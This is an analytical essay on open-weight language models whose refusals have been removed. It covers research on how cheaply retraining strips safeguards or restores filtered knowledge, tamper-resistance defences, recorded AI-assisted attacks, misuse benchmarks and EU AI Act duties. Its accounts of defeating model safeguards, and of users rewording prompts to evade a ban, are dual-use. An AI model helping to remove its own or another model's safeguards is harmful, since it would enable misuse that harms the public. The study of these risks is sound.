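If most of the benefits come from running a model locally, one could allow that and discourage the removal of refusals. The objection is that the developer would still decide what adults may ask on their own computers. Users would own the machine and the file but would have to accept a judgement made in California or Hangzhou by people who never saw the request and whom they cannot question.

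Users can choose between developers, and the gap between 1% and 95% in biology shows how much that choice can matter. But developers determine how wide the choice is. If they all trained in the same refusals, perhaps because a government required it, switching models would no longer help. Users who can change the weights would still have a way out, but only because a developer's safeguards are hard to protect once the weights are public.

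A stronger argument, based on autonomy, is that users do not need to prove they have been wrongly refused. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use its power over a person against their will only to prevent harm to others. On that view, an adult who writes explicit fiction about invented adult characters, or asks a blunt question about recreational drugs, does not have to explain themselves to anyone, since any risk is mostly their own. Sokhansanj applies the same argument to politics, where a local model lets people draft campaign material or explore policy ideas without a company or a state watching.

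Mill's principle also limits the user's freedom. A fraudulent email harms its recipient, and a sexual story about a real colleague harms that colleague if the author shares it around the office. Neither victim consented. Many countries go further and forbid some material, such as sexual images of children, even if nobody else sees it.

Refusals are a crude way to enforce this limit, because a manager training staff to spot fraud and a real fraudster can ask for the same email. Refusing is unfair to the manager, but answering may help the fraudster take someone's savings. Supporters of autonomy would rather punish the fraud itself than restrict everyone who might commit it, as we do with word processors and telephones. This argument is more persuasive when the police can find the fraudster and the model adds little to what the fraudster could have done without it.

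A user's autonomy can justify removing the refusals from their own copy of a model and using it alone, but it does not by itself justify publishing that copy. Publishing gives the same freedom to strangers whose purposes the user does not know.

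## Do a developer's safeguards survive once the weights are public?

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the only safeguards that remain are those trained into the weights, and anyone able to retrain the model can remove its refusals. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model works better, but someone with the right text can still add it later through training. Recent estimates put the computing cost below $100.

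### Why the protections come off

Some developers offer external safeguards with the weights, but people who run the models don't have to use them. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, for example, have all published filtering models to accompany their open-weight models (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

Refusals take more effort to remove because they are in the weights, but they are fairly shallow. A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Safety training comes afterwards and is much shorter. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, Jain and colleagues argued that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses an ability without removing it. A little more training can bring the ability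 back.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the resources needed to do so. Research on defences is therefore largely about the size of that increase.

### The 21-model study

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo in Canada and the non-profit FAR.AI, altered 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families in nine ways. Seven imitated what someone who wants a harmful model might do, and two imitated a firm retraining a model on harmless text for its own purposes. Because results depend heavily on the settings, software tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of a model and an alteration.

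An automated grader scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher marks to answers that complied specifically and convincingly. Hossain and colleagues then took the highest-scoring version of each model, excluding any that had lost more than a tenth of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The limit matters because a badly damaged model may comply with any request but give few useful answers. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one Qwen model's score on the knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%.

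Even with that rule, every model reached a harm score above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. This fits the high compliance rates that Sokhansanj measured in modified models already in circulation. Retraining on harmless text also raised the scores, but by much less, so a firm could weaken its model's refusals unintentionally.

The University of Waterloo's press statement *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* generously describes the 21 models as some of the most popular open-weight models. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had already tried to strengthen, and several more were base models, which have had little or no safety training to lose. Mistral's chat model scored 0.64 before anyone altered it. None had more than about 8 billion parameters.

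Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller trial on two larger models. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.88 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, so greater size does not seem to help safeguards survive. They tested only defences based on refusal, and the grader judged how convincing the answers were, but nobody tried out the instructions. The scores are therefore good evidence that refusals can be removed, but much weaker evidence of how much harm would follow.

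Sirisha Rambhatla, a Waterloo professor who worked on the study, said that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Some companies offer a paid service for retraining their closed models, and customers can use it to weaken a model's refusals. But the company can inspect the customer's training data first.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Researchers have tried to make refusals, or the suppression of dangerous knowledge, harder to undo. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) describes one method, TAR. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attempt to alter the model and adjusts the weights so that the attempt achieves less.

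TAR's original results looked promising. An unprotected model scored 70.5% on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. An older method of suppressing the knowledge cut this to 31.2%, but retraining brought it back to an average of 64.9%. TAR cut the score to 28.1%, and retraining raised it to only 35.2%. However, TAR also lowered the score from 67.3% to 54.7% on knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

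Researchers usually measure retraining in steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that people who propose this type of defence often report that it survives thousands of steps or more, but outside testers have usually broken even the best of these defences within several hundred.

Hossain and colleagues tested a published Llama model that had gone through TAR. Its worst harm score was 0.76, against 0.88 for the ordinary version. But it scored only about 18% on the general-knowledge test, against 45% for the ordinary version, so a developer would struggle to persuade anyone to use it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from incorrect answers.

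They also applied seven methods of this kind, including TAR, to three models. None withstood the full range of alterations. Two cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, about what guessing would give, but deliberate alteration still produced average harm scores of 0.70 or more.

The defences did better when the model received only a little retraining on mostly harmless text. After some tuning, one of them cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07, but the same method only cut a Llama model's score from 0.56 to 0.41. Training of this kind may eventually protect a firm from accidents, but it does little to stop someone determined to remove the refusals.

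### Leaving dangerous material out

Removing a model's refusals makes it answer more requests but adds no knowledge, so another defence is to keep it from learning dangerous material.

How well a developer can remove a harmful ability from a model depends on the ability. Writing a fraudulent email takes almost no special knowledge, and a developer could not remove that ability without ruining the model for ordinary letters. Helping with a biological weapon depends on precise scientific facts, which come from a small part of the training text.

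O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this defence by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. In the strictest version they dropped all flagged documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining set. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and let harmless ones through. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

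"Deep Ignorance" tested models whose pretraining data had been filtered to remove text related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless biology questions as a proxy for knowledge of such weapons. When the models could not compare the possible answers side by side, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was no worse than that of an unfiltered model. They also withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand.

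Filtering still has drawbacks. It leaves vaccine researchers as well as terrorists with a model that is less useful for virology. O'Brien and colleagues erred on the side of removing too much, and they acknowledge that this could affect the model in ways that standard tests miss. Developers also have to filter the data before pretraining, so the method can't help with models already in circulation.

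A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well, so a user could get round the filter by connecting the model to a search tool. They note that such a user could read the search results directly, which limits how much the model adds. A second defence, added after pretraining, stopped the models from using the passage, but no defence they tried withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage.

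Filtering training data does little to make a model less willing to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to alter than unfiltered ones. They suggest this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from few documents, whereas rudeness or readiness to comply needs no precise knowledge. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons but would do little about fraud or abuse. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues leave it as an open question.

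### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much retraining. They hoped the shortage of good training text would be the real obstacle, since the dataset and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, worked out what the computing would cost. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two processors for four runs of retraining:

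2 processors × 17 hours ÷ 4 runs = 8.5 processor-hours per run

Maiwald and colleagues rounded this up to 10 hours and assumed a price of $5 an hour, which gives $50. They say anyone who already had suitable text and knew how to retrain a model could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. They interpret the original result less favourably than O'Brien and colleagues did, treating 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge. Under either interpretation, the cost of computing is not much of a barrier.

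One experiment used protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. Researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Leaving out these proteins made the models worse at predictions about them, especially the larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost $47 to $79 in computing for the largest model.

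Viral sequences are available in public databases, so an attacker would not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues hoped for. There might still be a shortage of written instructions that few people possess. Nobody has measured how much of this text an attacker would need, and that amount would be a better guide to the value of filtering than the price of computing.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists filtering among the most durable defences because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. Someone can still teach the model that capability, as Maiwald and colleagues did, and the framework recommends combining filtering with other defences.

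Newer methods may make safeguards harder to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that the model could still learn from the rest of the page. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth of the computing. They saw no noticeable loss in other subjects, and the filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one.

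Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much retraining text as a filtered-only model to match an unfiltered one. Even a 20-fold increase on $50 would bring the cost to only $1,000. Both studies used small models and a harmless subject. If the result held for larger models and dangerous subjects, it would matter most where suitable text is scarce.

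### Testing the worst case before release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. The findings can inform the decision to release it, but they don't protect it afterward. In 2025, OpenAI asked whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, until it reached the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, that level means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

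In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training tools, and cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging the model's general ability. They then trained it further in biology and hacking.

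The results show why a model's willingness to answer and its knowledge need separate tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. The model stayed below expert level at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, and extra training made little difference to its performance on them. Neither version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

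The altered model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", on almost all of the company's tests. On external tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the altered model did not reach "High", and the company released the weights.

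Wallace and colleagues also checked OpenAI's filtering. The company had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. Halving the text on a subject is much milder than removing it, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that the difference matters.

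OpenAI was testing its own product, but it published the test's weaknesses. The extra training data was limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. An attacker might gain more by giving the model the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

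Their comparison with rivals estimates marginal risk, the harm a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this alone, because open models could become very dangerous through a series of releases that are each only slightly more capable than the last.

The worst case can also get worse over time, because attackers may gain better training methods and better tools to connect to the model, even though the weights OpenAI tested in August 2025 will not change. Any rule requiring such tests would have to specify whether to repeat them after release, when a bad result could no longer stop the downloads.

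### Missing techniques and missing measurements

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems in five groups. Some are technical problems that nobody has a working method to solve. Others are measurement problems, where nobody can reliably tell how well existing methods work or what happens to a model after release.

| Group | Problems | Mainly technical or measurement? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
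| Training data | 3 | Both | Accurate filtering across languages and at large scale; a way to predict which abilities a given text will teach |
| Resistance to alteration | 3 | Technical | Defences that survive retraining, including when the user supplies the dangerous information |
| Tests of altered models | 4 | Measurement | Agreed tests, a realistic worst case, a way to choose which alterations to try, and a way to test thousands of models |
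| Staged release | 3 | Technical | Practical ways to give people partial access before publishing all the weights |
| Tracing models | 3 | Both | Marks that survive alteration; ways to work out where a file came from and how its maker trained it |

Gaps in what developers disclose and in how researchers measure defences make each other worse. Filtering training data worked for O'Brien and colleagues but apparently did little for OpenAI, and it is hard to find out why because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. Researchers variously measure the steps, tokens, computing or effort needed to undo a defence, and a defence that looks strong on one measure may look weak on another. Hossain and colleagues' common set of tests helps researchers compare defences, but it does not cover every way of altering a model.

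Developers report little about how well their safeguards resist alteration. Casper and colleagues read the documents for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing or filtering training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training to resist alteration, and only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered version of its model. The other developers may have done more than they reported. Casper and colleagues also point out that private developers have little incentive to pay for research on defences against alteration, and that even a good defence will resist only a certain amount of retraining.

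## What harm can be traced to these models?

Anyone can cheaply remove a model's refusals, but this causes harm only if someone then uses the model to do damage. Police, journalists and researchers have recorded some cases of people using AI in attacks and crimes. Where the tool is known, most cases involve a chatbot run by a company. The evidence against uncensored models comes mainly from tests, which measure what a model might help someone do.

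### What the model adds

A fraudster who writes a phishing email with an uncensored model might have written it anyway, or paid someone else to. Marginal risk leaves out whatever would have happened regardless:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

The extra harm a model causes through a particular crime can be estimated by comparing what people can do with the model to what they could already do with a search engine, a textbook or a knowledgeable friend. The model might add speed, accuracy or a skill the person lacked. The estimate also depends on existing defences, since a more convincing phishing email does little extra harm if the victim's email provider blocks it or the bank stops the payment.

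Estimates of the harm an uncensored model adds can differ widely and still be right, depending on what the model is compared with. It may add a lot compared with a search engine but much less compared with a company's chatbot, because those chatbots also answer many harmful requests. In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, eight of ten chatbots helped testers posing as teenagers plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Compared with the original open-weight model, an uncensored copy adds only its willingness to answer.

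Companies have defences against misuse that a local copy lacks. GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic test new models for extremist misuse, although neither company defines extremism in the documents it publishes with those models. The defences that still work against someone running a model on a laptop are mostly those that don't depend on the model, such as spam filters, bank checks, controls on explosives and ordinary police work.

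### Attacks and plots on record

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps technology companies and governments deal with terrorist activity online, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence (*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, press release, 1 July 2026). The cases involve at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths. That total covers all deaths in attacks where AI played some part, and many of the victims might have died even without AI. The published totals do not separate local or altered models from company chatbots.

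GNET lists three cases from 2025, in Las Vegas, Finland and New York. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1625*, French investigators say a man used ChatGPT to research explosives for an attack in Paris, which he denies planning. The only claim involving an uncensored model comes from the Counter Extremism Project, which reported that a user in a pro-ISIS chat room said he had used one to research blowing up Trump Tower (Puresource News).

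| Case | What AI reportedly did | Tool named |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Discussed a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II | A companion chatbot |
| Las Vegas explosion, January 2025 | Gave guidance on explosives | ChatGPT |
| School stabbing in Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Helped a 16-year-old draft a manifesto and prepare | None |
| Device thrown onto New York subway tracks, June 2025 | Helped make the device, according to the man arrested | None, only "AI" |
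| Alleged plot in Paris | Answered questions about explosives | ChatGPT |
| Pro-ISIS chat room | Answered questions about explosives, according to the user | An unnamed "uncensored" AI |

Only the case in the last row involves an uncensored model, and the evidence for it is a boast in a chat room. The two cases that list no tool could have involved a local model, but nothing in the accounts suggests it. GNET warns that it is hard to tell what difference AI made in the 2025 cases.

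No company logs the use of local models, which could explain why they are missing from these records. This explanation is weaker for terrorism than for other crimes, because the police usually identify the attacker and search their devices, so they should eventually find a local model if one was used. The near-absence of local models in terrorism cases is therefore modest evidence that attackers rarely use them. The same reasoning doesn't hold for online fraud, where the police often never find the culprit. Court cases also run months or years behind what people are doing now.

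In principle, local use also removes a chance to prevent an attack. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Digital Public Square, describes a shooting that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team recommended warning the police, but the company did not. If the attacker had used a model on a laptop, there would have been no safety team to recommend a warning. How much that matters depends on how often companies act on what they see.

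### Crime forums and paid services

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues mostly measured what people offer and advertise. They collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications built on such models for erotic role play, hacking or writing malicious code. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. None of the 32 listings is evidence of a completed crime, and people who sell illegal services have reason to exaggerate.

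They also define malicious use very broadly. They classified the models by their makers' descriptions, and their ten "malicious functionalities" include sexual content and medical advice. Of 11,598 models, 3,446 offered sexual role play and 413 offered help with offensive cybersecurity. Much of the sexual role play is probably lawful adult fiction. Of 229 GitHub programs that used these models, they classed 14 as malicious, all of them for role play or storytelling. That is about 6%, whereas 10a Labs put the share at a quarter.

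The download figures in the study are even less useful as a measure of crime. The most downloaded "uncensored" model, with nearly 20 million downloads, is an original release from the French company Mistral, published without safety training. The next four are also original releases. Lin and colleagues reasonably count these models because they will produce harmful text, but their popularity is not evidence of demand for models that someone has altered.

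Researchers who study criminals directly have found limited effects so far. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026), a review of the evidence, reports that generative AI has not yet significantly disrupted the cybercrime ecosystem. The break-in at Hugging Face, one of the best-documented AI attacks of 2026, did not involve open weights, since the models involved were OpenAI's own.

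Sexual material involving children is different, because producing it is itself a crime in many countries and there may be no later step at which a bank or email provider could intervene. Lin and colleagues describe a paid erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran renamed uncensored models. Journalists had reported that some of the prompts on it described child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users reworded theirs to get round the ban. This is a recorded harm involving uncensored models, but they ran on the computers of an operator, whom investigators can find.

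The clearest warnings about local use concern images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse images, warned that offenders were using downloaded image generators to make such images offline, where nobody could detect them. The warning shows that some offenders will run a model at home when company services refuse them, but it is not evidence about uncensored chatbots, because image generators are a different kind of program from language models.

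### The terrorism benchmark

The most direct test of altered models is a benchmark that Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. The organisation put nearly 2,500 questions based on real terrorist activity to 27 leading models, 23 of them open-weight. Each model had one attempt at each question, with no follow-up. Graders compared the answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web in a similar time, and judged that about a third gave real assistance. The models fully refused 57% of the questions. In another 15% of cases, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content.

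Two of the 27 were open-weight models whose refusals someone had removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of questions, the other 25 must have fully refused about 61% on average and given at least some answer to the other 39%. Both altered models therefore complied more than twice as often as the unaltered average. Sokhansanj found a similar result with a different set of questions, although two altered models are a small sample.

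A high compliance rate does not mean that the answers were useful. Tech Against Terrorism says that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, and it reports only the compliance rate for the two altered models. Across all 27 models, about 43% of responses were something other than a full refusal and about 33% gave real help. Roughly a quarter of the responses that weren't full refusals therefore added little to what a web search would find, and that share might be higher for a small altered model.

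The unaltered models' compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the questioner claimed to be doing research, even though the technical content of the request stayed the same. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting hold of guns. An uncensored model would therefore help someone planning a knife attack less than someone planning a bombing, since ordinary models already answer most questions about knives. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi.

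Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism and directs the benchmark, calls the results a minimum, because real users can rephrase a question or keep asking. That is fair for the help a persistent user could get, but not for harm, since nobody acted on the answers. The test covered only English and only 26 of the roughly 150 types of misuse on the organisation's list, so the overall figure of a third could rise or fall once the rest are tested. Hadley's organisation funded the benchmark and offers to help developers apply it, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test. A press account, *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, gives slightly different totals, with 32% of more than 2,300 requests producing usable information.

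### Would terrorists use it?

Glazzard and colleagues, security researchers at Coventry University, think people overstate the danger of terrorists using language models. They ask what a technology offers terrorists in practice, how easily terrorists can get it and what effect it has. They accept that language models make it quicker to write propaganda and research a target. But terrorists could already do both, and faster propaganda may help them little when everyone can produce endless text and few people have time to read it. They found little evidence that chatbots can automate recruitment, which usually depends on personal relationships, or that anyone has used one to create a new kind of weapon.

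They argue from history that terrorists adopt new ways of communicating quickly but prefer weapons that are cheap and familiar. The Provisional IRA built bombs with a parking timer made for motorists. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s but has never demonstrated a serious capability. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, analysts at the think tank CSIS similarly expect AI's effects to be cumulative rather than revolutionary. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, criticise the common assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully.

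Hadley agrees with most of this but draws a different conclusion. He argues that if terrorists want tools that are cheap, simple, adaptable and hard to detect, an altered model on private hardware suits them very well. He also thinks critics look too hard for a single answer that turns a harmless person into a bomber, when a long conversation could do damage by settling doubts and offering encouragement.

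Hadley is partly right. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that terrorists may avoid AI because they fear surveillance, and that using it may give the authorities early warning, but neither point applies to a model run on a laptop. Their other reasons still hold. A local model cannot supply materials, practical skill or religious authority, and it makes factual mistakes just as hosted models do. It is also less convenient than the chatbot already on someone's phone, which seems to be what the people in the recorded cases used.

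Both sides are arguing mainly about AI in general. To settle the question about uncensored local models, researchers would need to know how many people planning attacks were refused by an ordinary chatbot and then looked for an altered model. Nobody has published a study of this.

### From good answers to working biology

Biological weapons are the case where a small increase in ability could kill the most people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this risk in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet only. Over eight weeks, both groups worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

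The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), and they got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and participants who used them more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

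The trial cannot rule out a useful amount of help. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish, but so few did that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean the models hindered people, to 2.62 times.

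The participants used the best closed models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, rather than uncensored local models. The trial is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a very capable model with few external safeguards, though the models it used were probably more capable than anything that would fit on a laptop. That gap is smaller for the largest open-weight models now available. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, several months after the trial ended (CAISI (2026)).

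Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks for which the study had expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

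The two studies are consistent if language models are much better at answering questions about biology than at teaching someone to do lab work. Hong's participants had to keep cells alive and choose the right materials from a stock list. A real attacker would also have to buy the materials and set up a laboratory. But newer models make fewer mistakes and people are getting better at using them, so a trial from the summer of 2025 is a poor guide to what a novice could do in late 2026.

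Zhang's study also found that almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case for blaming uncensored models in particular, because removing the refusals would have added very little for them.

### Hacking and the gap behind closed models

Software can carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, so computer tests come closer to real harm here than in biology. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes one test, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the evaluators had deliberately made vulnerable. They gave the model initial access, and it completed the attack in one of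 ten attempts.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. The gap was wider on a second test, in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The leading American models gained full control in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. No one was defending the simulated network, so a real attack on a well-run company would be harder.

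Other evidence suggests that open models are only a few months behind closed ones. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, had hacking abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. That is a lag of about four months, compared with about six for its overall abilities. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and on longer simulated attacks, and found that the gap had shrunk this year. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is UK AISI's.

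A lag of four months is compatible with a score of 0 against 20, because closed models improved quickly between February and July. A government deciding how fast hospitals must update their software needs the lag, which better indicates how long defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes freely available. A bank that wants to know whether its systems are safe this week needs the scores, since they are the better guide to what an attacker with open weights can do today.

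GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, may have narrowed the gap further, though so far the evidence comes mainly from Z.ai itself. Z.ai trained the model specifically to find software flaws and reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came behind both at developing working attacks. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security firms, then published the weights on 25 August. On another hacking test, Z.ai adjusted the time limit to each model's speed, so the scores don't show how the models compare in the same amount of time, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

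*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may be greater than the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to gain full control in any of the 41 tasks. That is a fair point about open models in July but weak evidence about GLM-5.3, a later model that its maker had trained for this kind of work.

These results have little bearing on models run on laptops. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each it needs 1,400 GB of memory, the total in almost 90 laptops with 16 GB each. A criminal who wanted to use it would have to rent servers, buy very expensive hardware or find an operator willing to run it. Renting servers or using an operator would involve another company that may keep records. The two institutes did not test the models that most people run at home, which are hundreds of times smaller.

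An attacker also does not always need an uncensored copy. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks with its safeguards intact, and OpenAI found in 2025 that the original version of its open-weight model never refused the hacking tasks. In hacking, most of the added risk seems to come from publishing a capable model at all, and removing its refusals adds much less risk than it does for questions about explosives.

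## What does a developer answer for after publishing the weights?

Developers decide whether to publish a capable model, but they have less legal responsibility than that choice might imply. In the European Union, regulators can demand documents from many developers and a risk assessment from those with the largest models. Victims seeking compensation are in a weaker position than regulators, because the EU's new product liability rules exclude much free software and American courts have rarely held a manufacturer responsible for what a criminal did with an altered product.

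### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks. The provider is normally the developer, wherever it is based, if it makes the model available in the EU. Uploading the weights to a public repository counts as making the model available, and the duties then fall on the uploader, not the repository.

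The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model is general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. Researchers often estimate the total like this:

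training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Meta's Llama 3 8B, takes about 7.2 × 10^23 floating-point operations, so a model that fits on a laptop can be well over the threshold.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

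| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
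| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

The Act grants the exemptions because a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already disclosed much of what the documents would contain. The weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties connected with copyright remain. Neither duty concerns what the model will say or how easily someone can remove its refusals.

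To qualify, the developer must not charge for the model. The Commission's definition of charging includes making the weights free for academics but not for companies, and offering the model only on a website that carries advertisements. Optional paid services do not count, so a company can publish weights for free and also sell access to a hosted version.

### Where the exemption ends

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per weight per token, that is about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The 8-billion-weight version is far below it. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much computation.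 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

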